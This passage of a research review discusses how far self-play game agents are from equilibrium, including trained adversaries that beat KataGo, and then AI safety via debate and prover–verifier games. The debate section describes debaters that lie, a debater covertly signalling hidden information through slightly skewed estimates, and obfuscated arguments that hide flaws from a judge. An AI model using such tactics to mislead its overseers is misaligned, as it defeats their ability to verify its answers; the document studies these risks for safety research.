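The first term is the expected value of an action a drawn from π. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The second term therefore pulls the policy toward a fixed reference ρ, often uniformly random play, which counteracts the cycling of plain self-play in games such as rock-paper-scissors. The third term keeps the new policy near the current policy πₜ.

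On the scale from 0 to 0.5, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.07 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.10 in a version of hidden-move Hex. Timbers and colleagues trained a plain self-play agent on a small version of Liar's Dice, and its exact exploitability was 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.39 of random play. The games and training budgets differ, so regularisation may not account for the whole gap. But Rudolph and colleagues found that the amount of regularisation made a drastic difference within their own games. One common form of regularisation is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and its best settings were between 0.05 and 0.2. Widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01, which may be why ordinary self-play looked so poor in earlier comparisons.

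Exploitability also depends on the choice of reference policy. In *EMAgnet* (2026), all the regularised methods tested reached low exploitability in three small games. The games were then modified so that players could forfeit at every turn, which no sensible player would do. A uniformly random reference kept pulling the agent's policy toward forfeiting. A reference based on the agent's own recent versions moved away from forfeiting as the agent learned to avoid it, and this produced the least exploitable policies in all three modified games. Most legal moves in many large games are similarly useless, so regularisation toward random play may do more harm there.

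A table with a separate entry for each situation did much better than any neural network. After 512 passes through the game, one variant of CFR had an exploitability of at most 0.0005 in all four board games. In three of them, fictitious play was roughly 190 to 800 times as exploitable after the same number of passes. An algorithm can therefore get close to equilibrium in games with millions of situations if it can visit all of them.

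The double oracle method had some of the worst results, even though it has a convergence guarantee. It builds a population of policies, each a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones, and the mixture converges to equilibrium if the best responses are exact. The version that Rudolph and colleagues tested learns its best responses by trial and error. Across 50 combinations of settings, its median exploitability was between 0.49 and 0.50 in each of the four board games. All methods had a budget of ten million steps, and exploitability might have fallen further with more training. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that they tested only one of dozens of double oracle methods, and that four of their five games are similar.

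### Trained exploiters in larger games

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how often a digit occurs across all hands. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained an agent called Solly on versions with three digits per hand (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2025). They used regularised Nash dynamics, a self-play method that repeatedly solves a regularised version of the game and then updates the reference policy. They also trained exploiters against frozen versions of Solly from different stages of training.

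In the three-player game, an exploiter facing two copies of Solly won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 units against later versions. The maximum is 2 units per round, and a third copy of Solly would average zero. Solly became harder to exploit during self-play but was still some way from unexploitable.

In the two-player game, the exploiter won about 56% of 1,000 hands, so Solly's exploitability is at least 0.06. Experienced human players won 52 of 100 hands, a sample too small to distinguish their results from an even match. The exploiters trained for only a million steps, so longer training or a different method might raise the win rate. Dewey and colleagues also tried a network with layers four times as wide, but it did no better.

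*NashDreamer* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Battleship on a 5-by-5 board and to Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. When training with magnetic mirror descent ran three times as long, the trained exploiters' average gain fell by 31% in Battleship and 13% in Goofspiel. Against another agent, the exploiters in two of ten training runs did worse than the agent's own policy would have done. The agent looked hard to exploit in those runs because the exploiters had too little training.

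The results in no-press Diplomacy are less encouraging. In this version of the game, seven players move armies around a map of Europe at the same time and cannot talk. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues started from a network that imitated human games and improved it by self-play. Their best exploiters scored 48% on average against six copies of an agent, while a seventh copy would average one seventh, or 14%.

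The exploiters needed no training of their own. On each turn, they sampled moves for themselves and the six opponents, then chose the move with the best average result according to the agent's own value estimates. This method looks only one turn ahead, so a full best response would presumably do better.

Within a training run, nearly every new version of an agent beat all its predecessors, and a game-theoretic analysis of the versions showed steady improvement instead of cycling. Weaker exploiters, which saw only a few samples of the agent's play and did not use its value estimates, became less successful against later versions, but the success of the strongest exploiters hardly changed. An agent can therefore improve against all its earlier versions without fixing its largest weakness.

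Anthony and colleagues compared iterated best response, which responds only to the latest version of the agent, with two methods modelled on fictitious play, which responds to the average of past versions. In Diplomacy, the averaging methods were not clearly less exploitable. Averaging helped much more in Blotto, where players secretly divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With ten coins and three fields, every fixed division loses to some other, so iterated best response with exact responses remained fully exploitable at every step, while fictitious play became steadily less exploitable. With randomly sampled best responses instead of exact ones, even iterated best response became much less exploitable, because the randomness kept it from committing to a single division. The Diplomacy agents also used sampled responses, which may be why averaging helped so little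 there.

### Programs tested only by people

Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. DeepNash, presented in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned to play it with regularised Nash dynamics. It reached third place among players on the Gravon platform and won nearly every match against existing programs, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

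Its successor, Ataraxos, also relies on regularised self-play, with strong regularisation and policy updates early in training and weaker ones later. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues had it play 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. They told him that the program would not adapt to him and paid him extra for wins and draws. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won two of 40 games against it.

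None of these results comes from a trained adversary, and the main text on Ataraxos reports no test with one. Niemeijer had a reason and some time to look for weaknesses, which makes the series a better test than an ordinary match. But strong human players had faced Go programs for years before a trained adversary revealed the cyclic attack.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a self-play program came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on a public ladder for the game Generals.io. The program also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. The player who faced it 256 times won only 26% of those games, so if the program has a weakness that a person can exploit at will, that player did not find it.

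OpenAI Five, which controls a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2, faced many more opponents. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games when OpenAI opened it to the public in April 2019. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams, so few teams, if any, found a reliable way to beat it.

Players could repeatedly exploit OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one Dota. *More on Dota 2* (2017), a post by OpenAI, describes players who lured the computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map until the program lost by attrition. As in Go, the program had beaten top professionals and then lost to a plan that no sensible opponent in its training would have tried.

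### Putting exploiters into training

AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained partly against agents meant to exploit its weaknesses. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the main agents trained against themselves and a growing league of past agents. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Copies of both kinds of exploiter joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

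The exploiters gave the main agents much more varied opponents than copies of themselves would have. But the main agents' results against the exploiters do not measure exploitability, because the main agents trained against them. Similarly, each defended Go program beat the adversaries it had trained against but lost to the next adversary.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave trained victims against populations of opponents in two simple environments, then froze the victims and trained new adversaries to attack them. The adversaries needed more training to beat a victim that had faced a population, and larger populations gave more protection. The results leave open whether an attacker who trained for longer would still succeed.

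### What separates the hard targets from the easy ones

The results that can be put on a common scale run from almost zero to almost the maximum.

| Game | Agent | How measured | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 board games with hidden moves | Table-based CFR variant | Exact | 0.0005 or less |
| 3-by-3 board games with hidden moves | Magnetic mirror descent | Approximate, two games | About 0.07 and 0.10 |
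| 3-by-3 board games with hidden moves | Double oracle, median run | Exact | 0.49–0.50 |
| Liar's Dice, small version | Plain self-play | Exact | 0.40 |
| Liar's Poker, two players | Solly | Trained exploiter | At least 0.06 |
| Go | KataGo in 2022, 4,096 visits | Trained adversary | At least 0.47 |

KataGo's exploitability of 0.47 in Go is high partly because exploitability tends toward 0 or 0.5 in games without hidden information or dice. In poker or Liar's Dice, luck limits how often even a perfect exploiter can win. The 0.47 therefore doesn't mean that KataGo plays Go several times worse than Solly plays Liar's Poker.

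Regularisation appears to make a large difference in games with hidden information, where equilibrium play must be unpredictable and plain self-play tends to cycle. It would probably help KataGo less, because perfect play in Go requires no randomness and the adversarial training described earlier did not lead the program and its attackers to cycle. Making moves slightly more random would also not produce the carefully surrounded rings that were missing from KataGo's training games.

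Exploitability is closely connected with the size of the game. Cepheus and the table-based solvers covered every possible situation, and they have by far the lowest exploitability. The experimental no-limit program was nearly as hard to exploit within its simplified game, but it lost heavily once an opponent played outside it. This suggests that KataGo's failure is one example of a general problem, in which a learning method can work well in the situations it covers and give no protection outside them. Solly's modest losses came in a deliberately reduced game, so they can't show how the same method would do in a game as large as Go.

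The evidence on whether training against varied opponents makes agents less exploitable is mixed. Czempin and Gleave found that it made attacks harder, but the double oracle method also builds a population of opponents, and its agents were almost fully exploitable in most runs. A population probably helps if it contains opponents that can exploit the current agent, which requires good best responses, and if the agent trains enough to learn from them.

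Differences in how hard researchers searched for exploits also distort these comparisons. Local best response won eight times as much from Hyperborean 2013 when it waited two rounds before betting. Even well-designed exploiters can underestimate exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compared their trained exploiter with local best response in a simplified no-limit game, against opponents simple enough that their exact exploitability was known. Against random play, the trained exploiter recovered 99% of the true exploitability and local best response 65%. Against a player who always calls, local best response recovered 99% and the trained exploiter 69%.

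The exact results in limit poker and the small board games don't have this problem, so they are the strongest evidence that self-play can come very close to equilibrium. The good records of Ataraxos, OpenAI Five and the Generals.io program are weaker evidence, because their human opponents had few games in which to search for weaknesses. If the cyclic adversary's training had stopped during the long stretch when it made little progress, KataGo would have looked much harder to exploit than it was.

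## What an exploit proves about distance from equilibrium

KataGo's figure of at least 0.47 in the table above is the cyclic adversary's average score minus one half. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that depth is at least 0.473. The maximum is 0.5, the value for a program that always resigns on its first move, so by this measure the strongest public Go program of 2022 was almost as far from equilibrium as a program can be.

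### Turning win rates into bounds

The bound hardly depends on an exactly even split of colours. The adversary lost 27 of 1,000 games. If it had played only 300 games with one colour and lost all 27 there, it would have scored 91% with that colour and 100% with the other. The average of 95.5% would still give a lower bound of 0.455.

Small samples are a bigger problem. At ten million visits per move, Wang and colleagues played only 50 games, and the adversary won 36 of them, or 72%. That win rate gives a lower bound of 0.22, but the adversary may have been lucky. An adversary with a true win rate of 57.5% would win 36 or more games out of 50 about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 83.8% would win 36 or fewer about as rarely. These two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, and the lower one gives a more cautious bound of 0.075. Luck alone is unlikely to explain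 the whole result, since an adversary with a true win rate of 50% would do this well only about once in 770 attempts.

| KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Bound from the observed win rate | Bound from the low end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 0.473 | 0.461 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.075 |

The high end of the interval is not an upper bound on KataGo's exploitability, because a different adversary might do better. For the same reason, the falling bounds do not prove that deeper search makes KataGo less exploitable. At one million visits, the adversary let the ring escape in five games. If it had won those games too, it would have scored 46 out of 50 and the bound would have been 0.42.

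An adversary's score below one half doesn't prove that the victim is any distance from equilibrium, since a copy of the victim would score one half. After retraining against KataGo's May 2023 network, the adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, or 47%, a score that would be possible even against a program with zero exploitability.

The blunders in those 188 games are still real. Under the Elo system, which converts expected scores into rating differences, a player who scores 47% is only 21 points weaker than the opponent. Yet a novice had beaten the version of the adversary that this one started from. Tony Wang, who was that novice, makes a similar argument in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from early 2023. The original adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, and a player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would have a rating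 of about 3,245, high enough for the world's top 250. A weak player who scores that well must be exploiting a specific flaw, even though the average score gives no bound on the distance from equilibrium.

Even if an adversary wins less than half its games overall, its results for each colour might prove that KataGo is exploitable, because a best response can use a different policy as Black and as White. Suppose the adversary won 60% of its games as White and 34% as Black, and a copy of KataGo would win half its games with either colour. An opponent that used the adversary's policy as White and KataGo's own as Black would average 55%, which would prove an exploitability of at least 0.05.

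### Why the gap is almost all or nothing

If a program always makes the same move in the same position, and the game has no ties, chance or hidden information, its exploitability can only be 0 or 0.5, because an opponent that finds one winning sequence of moves can repeat it in every game. A bound of 0.47 therefore reveals less about KataGo's play than it would if exploitability rose gradually as programs got worse.

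An exploitability of zero requires the program to win against every possible sequence of moves when it has the colour that wins with perfect play. It requires nothing with the other colour, so a program that resigned on its first move whenever it had the losing colour could still have an exploitability of zero. Ties allow one more value. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a best response to a deterministic program scores 0.5 or 1 with each colour, so the program's exploitability is 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

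In a toy game, one player chooses one of 1,000 openings and the other answers. For each opening, one answer wins the game and all others lose it. The players take turns opening, and a player who knows every right answer can't lose when answering. Against someone who opens at random, a player who knows 999 of the answers makes an average of one mistake per thousand games when answering. A best response always chooses the remaining opening and answers correctly when its turn comes, so it wins every game, which makes this player as exploitable as one who knows no answers.

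| Answers the player knows | Games lost when answering random openings | Exploitability | Openings an attacker has to try, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0 | None works |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | About 500 |
| 500 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | About 2 |
| 0 | All | 0.5 | 1 |

The figures in the last column are for an attacker who tries the openings in random order without repeating any. Unlike exploitability, these figures distinguish the nearly perfect player from the hopeless one.

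Randomised play allows exploitability values in between. If the player gets the last opening right 90% of the time, a best response wins 10% of the games it opens and all of the games it answers. The player's exploitability is then (0.1 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.05.

KataGo chooses its moves partly at random, but this helps only when the search rates two moves about equally. In the basic version of the search, a move's probability is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its number of playouts and τ is the temperature setting. Suppose the search gives 90 playouts to a losing move and 10 to the move that would save the game. At a temperature of 1, KataGo would play the saving move 10% of the time. Tseng and colleagues list a temperature of 0.1 for everything after the early part of the game, which makes the odds against the saving move 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the playouts were split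 55 to 45 instead, KataGo would play the saving move about 12% of the time at that same temperature.

The effect of randomness also depends on how many mistakes the attacker needs. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of falling for a trick each time, and the attacker can try it 20 times in a game without penalty. The trick will work at least once in 88% of games. If the trick instead requires the program to miss a danger on 20 turns in a row, and the program has a 10% chance of detecting it each turn, the trick will work in 12% of games.

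The cyclic attack works only if KataGo makes many mistakes in a row. In the game described earlier, KataGo had more than 50 turns on which it could have saved its ring. If it had an independent chance of playing a saving move on each of 50 turns, it would lose 97.3% of its games only if that chance were about 1 in 1,800. KataGo's errors about rings are therefore systematic, and a little more randomness would not remove them.

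### What an attack costs

If exploitability is nearly all or nothing, the effort needed to find an exploit is more informative than the size of the gap. One way to account for effort is to limit the adversary's training budget. Let E(C) be the highest average score, minus one half, that any adversary trained with a budget of at most C can achieve against a frozen policy. E(C) never decreases as C grows, and it never exceeds ordinary exploitability.

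Tseng and colleagues define the reverse quantity, the least training compute an adversary needs to reach a chosen win rate while using no more compute per move than the victim. Finding either quantity exactly would mean trying every possible training method. A successful attack that uses training compute C gives a lower bound on E(C) and an upper bound on the training compute an adversary needs to reach the win rate it achieved.

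An attacker can get an opponent equal to the victim, which scores 50% against it, by repeating the victim's entire training or, with access to the weights, by copying them without any training. An attack is therefore informative to the extent that it scores well above 50% with well below 100% of the victim's training compute.

The table gives each adversary's total training compute as a share of its target's. For the 2022 network, the shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimate that KataGo's training took 21,681 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues had estimated at least 15,881 GPU-days by assuming that each training position from later games took at least as much compute as one from earlier games. Tseng and colleagues count each later position as taking 25% more compute because KataGo had begun to search more deeply in self-play.

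| Adversary | Target | Cost share | Target's visits | Win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | KataGo, June 2022 | 0.1% | No search | 99.9% | 0.50 |
| Cyclic, early version | KataGo, June 2022, patched | 3.5% | 4,096 | 64.6% | 0.15 |
| Cyclic, later version | KataGo, June 2022, patched | 5.6% | 4,096 | 94% | 0.44 |
| Cyclic, final version | KataGo, June 2022 | 10% | 4,096 | 97% | 0.47 |
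| Cyclic, final version | KataGo, June 2022 | 10% | 10 million | 72% | 0.22 |
| Cyclic, retrained | KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% | No bound |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% | 0.15 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65,536 | 27% | No bound |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% | 0.06 |
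| Atari | Program after nine defences | 5% | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
| Stalling | Program after nine defences | 9% | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| Ninth | Program after nine defences | 26% | 4,096 | 59% | 0.09 |
| Ninth | Program after nine defences | 26% | 65,536 | 42% | No bound |
| Transformer attack | Transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% | 0.28 |

The passing and cyclic attacks give almost the same bound on KataGo's distance from equilibrium, but the two flaws were very different. The cyclic attack took about 109 times as much compute, and the passing attack stopped working once KataGo searched a few dozen positions per move.

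The early versions of the cyclic adversary trace part of the curve E(C). Against the patched program, the bound rises from 0.15 to 0.44 as the compute share goes from 3.5% to 5.6%, which brings it close to its maximum. An attacker who ran out of compute slightly earlier would have found a much lower bound for KataGo.

The gap can also reflect ordinary weakness rather than a flaw. The undefended 2022 network scored 66% against the program after nine defences, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.16, compared with 0.09 from the ninth adversary. But the 2022 network won by playing better Go, and training it took 77% as much compute as training its opponent. The ninth adversary took 26% as much to train and won by capturing rings that an amateur could have saved.

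The percentages depend on how much compute went into training the target as well as the adversary. The big adversary used 9% of its target's training compute and the original cyclic adversary used 10%, but the big adversary took more GPU-days to train (3,671 compared with 2,223). The figures also exclude unsuccessful training runs, and a few assume more efficient settings than the researchers used. For example, the additional training for the attack on the transformer took 711 GPU-days, which Tseng and colleagues reduce to 409 to correct for a slow number format.

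The gift, atari and stalling adversaries can win without searching more than their opponents. They originally examined 600 positions per move against opponents that examined 512, but when Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search to 64 positions per move, they still won between 55% and 91% of their games. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

### What a failed attack shows

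A failed attack is evidence about the adversary that was tried, but much less about the best possible one. The gift adversary lost 200 straight games to the May 2024 network, which suggests that its true win rate against that network is below 2%. But the big adversary beat the same network in most games, even at a much greater search depth.

In the nine rounds of attack and defence, several attacks failed against programs that were still exploitable. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat once those programs searched 16 or more positions. Without further attacks, these three programs would have looked like successful defences, but the ninth adversary exploited all of them, even when they searched 4,096 positions.

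More compute would not necessarily have made the failed attacks succeed. The fifth adversary trained for 862 GPU-days without getting past opponents that used 32 visits, while the seventh reached opponents with 64 visits in 491 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little. They do not rule out that the three programs really did take more compute to attack. That would be an improvement, even if their exploitability had not changed.

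An adversary trained against one target can also exploit another. The ninth adversary won 66% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. In the reverse test, the continuous adversary won only 5% of its games against the program after nine defences, a more reassuring result.

Attacks can fail even against programs that are beatable. In the early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program they had trained with AlphaZero's method. The program could beat Stockfish at difficulty level 5 but not at higher levels. Their attack succeeded against an early training snapshot of the program but failed against snapshots with at least twice as much training. The researchers think the adversary never won a game by chance, so it had no wins to learn from. They suggest starting the adversary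 from a network that has already learned to play, instead of from random weights.

A failed search for an exploit is stronger evidence that none exists if the method usually finds exploits when they do exist. Tseng and colleagues trained six of their adversaries mostly against shallow searches, and three of these also worked against deep ones. As a rough guide, suppose each training run has a 50% chance of finding an attack that works against deep searches, if one exists. Someone who was 90% sure that a program had such a weakness should still be 82% sure after one failed run and 53% sure after three. If the runs use the same method and starting point, they will tend to fail together, so three failures should lower that confidence by less.

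A failure to find an exploit is more convincing if the same method, with the same budget, has recently beaten similar programs. Starting from several different adversaries and raising the victim's search in small steps also helps. With these precautions, repeated failures are decent evidence that E(C) is low for budgets up to the one used, but poor evidence about a best response, which might need far more compute or a strategy that the training method never explores.

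### Four kinds of distance

"Far from equilibrium" can mean at least four things, and KataGo's results differ greatly between them.

| Kind of distance | How to measure it | Result for KataGo in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to a best response | Exact calculation, which is impossible for Go | Between 0.47 and 0.5 at 4,096 visits |
| Loss to an affordable adversary | Training an adversary on a fixed budget | At least 0.44 at 5.6% of KataGo's training compute, with the passing patch |
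| Error rate in ordinary play | Checking moves in typical games against perfect or much stronger play | Mostly unknown, but large rings in danger arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games |
| Blunders a human would avoid | Letting a human take over at critical moments | Amateurs could have saved almost all the rings |

Only the loss to a best response measures distance from equilibrium in the mathematical sense. A program may do well on this measure and badly on another, or the reverse. Suppose a program's only mistake is too subtle for any human or existing computer to exploit. A perfect opponent would still win every game, so the program's exploitability could be 0.5 even though no person could improve any of its moves. By contrast, the 47% result against the May 2023 network gives no bound on exploitability, but the network made many mistakes that an amateur would have avoided.

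Under Tseng and colleagues' human standard, an observer who knows everything picks the moments at which a person of ordinary skill, who does not know what will happen next, takes over from the program. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, the simplest test is whether the person would win a game that the program would have lost.

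Each condition excludes a misleading comparison. People who chose when to step in would have to spot the program's blind spots in advance, and people who knew how the game had gone would have an unfair advantage. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Intentionally" excludes beginners who capture stones that are already dead, which usually wastes moves but occasionally prevents a cyclic attack. Beginners stop doing this as they improve, and so lose the protection.

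The standard also depends on which opponents the program faces. Tseng and colleagues imagine a much stronger opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human taking over. Every program would fail the test against this opponent, however well it played. They therefore limit the test to opponents that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of compute.

The right measure for someone who wants to use a program depends on who will play against it. If opponents are not looking for weaknesses, the error rate in ordinary play matters most. If they are, the program's loss to an adversary that people could realistically build matters more, and the resources an attack requires indicate how many people could carry one out.

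### Are these programs superhuman?

The answer depends partly on which of these measures one means. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it reliably. The essay's title originally said that Go was no longer "solved", but readers objected that a solved game is one for which perfect play is known.

One commenter objected that the winning strategy was found by a training process, not by people on their own. That process used 7–14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. On this view, an opponent prepared by a computer is a special case, and KataGo remains superhuman against people who rely on human knowledge.

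The essay's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If a player used a computer to study the games of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, and found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, the win would still belong to the player, just as it would if the idea had come from a friend or a book. The commenter thought the case would be less clear if the player had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

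The author then pointed out that nobody can memorise every winning variation, so a person has to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, as people do when they learn tactics from a human teacher. The author also doubted that a weak player could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play the way the adversary exploits KataGo's. Another commenter expected Carlsen to already have an answer to the supposed refutation, since otherwise he would not keep playing the opening.

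The objection has some historical support. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before the trained adversaries found them. Yet people who play a bot online can face the same frozen program as often as they like and adjust their strategy.

Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's strength at about 4,500 Elo with 512 playouts per move, over 600 points above the best human. They based this on a chain of matches between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four top professionals. This method works only if results are transitive, and the adversary shows that they sometimes are not. However, there is also more direct evidence that KataGo is stronger than the best humans, since the world's top-ranked player needed a two-stone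 handicap to win a series against it in 2026.

It is reasonable to call KataGo superhuman at ordinary Go, against people who try to play good moves and have not studied its weaknesses. Its record against players who know the cyclic attack does not support the stronger claim that it beats any human. How those players learned the attack affects how impressive their wins are, but once the method is public, players can use it without the compute that found it. Kellin Pelrine, for example, won games with it without a computer's help.

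## What debate and prover–verifier theory promises, and what it leaves to training

If debaters or provers end up far from equilibrium, the judge or verifier may accept false answers. Theorists have proved much more about play at or very near an equilibrium than about how training reaches one.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and one network can play both sides, so training can use self-play. After training, users need only the opening answer.

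If two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice might answer Alaska and Bob might answer Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no statement left that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only a single line of argument, which each debater has tried to steer toward the other's weakest point, and never hears most of the arguments for either place.

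Irving and colleagues compare debate with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But if two copies of AlphaZero finish the game against each other from that move, the novice only has to count the score. The best move depends on the whole tree of possible games, yet a single game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best. The quality of that evidence depends on how well both sides play.

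The method assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If the assumption is true, they hope that both debaters tell the truth at every equilibrium, that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium, and that training is stable near it.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that an idealised debate, in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power, can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question (like n² or n³), even if the time required grows exponentially. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that have short proofs.

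Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are among the first million or so numbers, and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A false total always loses if Bob knows which half contains the error, but he could not feasibly compute that for numbers with hundreds of digits.

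Real debaters will at best play approximately optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near an equilibrium would sometimes overlook an argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Suppose an honest debater beats a liar in only 51% of debates, and that two liars win half each. If both debaters always lie, either could raise its win probability by just 0.01 by becoming honest, so the pair is within 0.01 of equilibrium without ever telling the truth. A useful guarantee about approximate equilibria therefore has to include how much lying lowers a debater's chance of winning.

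Training could also cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, so that lying starts to win again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to. In 2018, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge stably to optimal play.

### Prover–verifier games and the order of play

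*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with only one persuader. The prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier answers it. The verifier scores by answering correctly, while the prover scores by getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both score if the verifier says yes, so the game is not zero-sum.

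In one of their examples, the verifier has to decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign but can examine only a small part of the picture. The prover sends coordinates, and a good verifier looks there and answers yes only if it sees the plus sign. This protocol is complete because a helpful prover can always get a yes when yes is correct, and sound because no prover can get a yes when the correct answer is no.

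Whether an equilibrium of the game is a protocol of this kind depends on the order in which the players choose their policies and the question appears. If one player commits to a policy first and the other answers with a best response, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues analyse all eight possible orders. In the table, "necessary" means that every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" means that every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

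| Order of play | Number of orders | Necessary | Sufficient | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, then prover and question in either order | 2 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover and verifier together, then question | 1 | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | 1 | No | No | The prover avoids giving any information |
| Question at any point before the verifier | 4 | No | No | The verifier adopts a policy that gives the right answer to that one question |

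The bad equilibrium in the second row is easy to construct. Suppose half the correct answers are yes and the verifier can only guess without help. The verifier ignores every message and gives yes a probability of 50%, and the prover sends the same meaningless message every time. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, because the verifier would ignore any proofs the prover started sending, and would find no proofs if it started checking. Training could therefore stop here with a verifier that has learned nothing.

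A verifier that commits first can avoid this outcome. If it commits to accepting only valid proofs, the prover's best response is to supply one whenever one exists, and the verifier is always right. Ignoring the prover would give the verifier a worse result, so ignoring the prover cannot be part of an equilibrium when the verifier commits first.

In their experiments, however, Anil and colleagues trained for the version in which both players choose simultaneously, because the calculations for a committed leader often take too much computing power. They then froze the verifier and tested it against stronger provers, since a good result in the simultaneous game does not guarantee a sound protocol. Their proof that ordinary gradient descent finds the right protocol covers only a toy problem in which the prover sees a single bit, cannot send the message "1" when the bit is 0, and wants the verifier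 to answer 1 every time. For larger problems, they warn that using a system before it reaches an equilibrium could lead to "unexpected behaviour", and they call for research on approximate equilibria.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited computing power is a problem for debate even if both sides play as well as they can. In the original version, an honest debater may have to simulate a computation with exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, although the judge inspects only a small part of it.

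Even when such a protocol reaches the correct verdict, a debater can pursue a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a version in which one debater estimates a probability at every step and the other may challenge the estimate. A challenge fails if the estimate is close enough to the truth, so the first debater can push many estimates slightly up or down to convey information about an unrelated question, with little risk of losing. The amount of information may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which limits such signals but gives the verifier more work.

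Debaters can avoid writing out most of an argument by splitting it into parts and debating only one, but this lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a factor could be practically impossible, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

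### Prover–estimator debate

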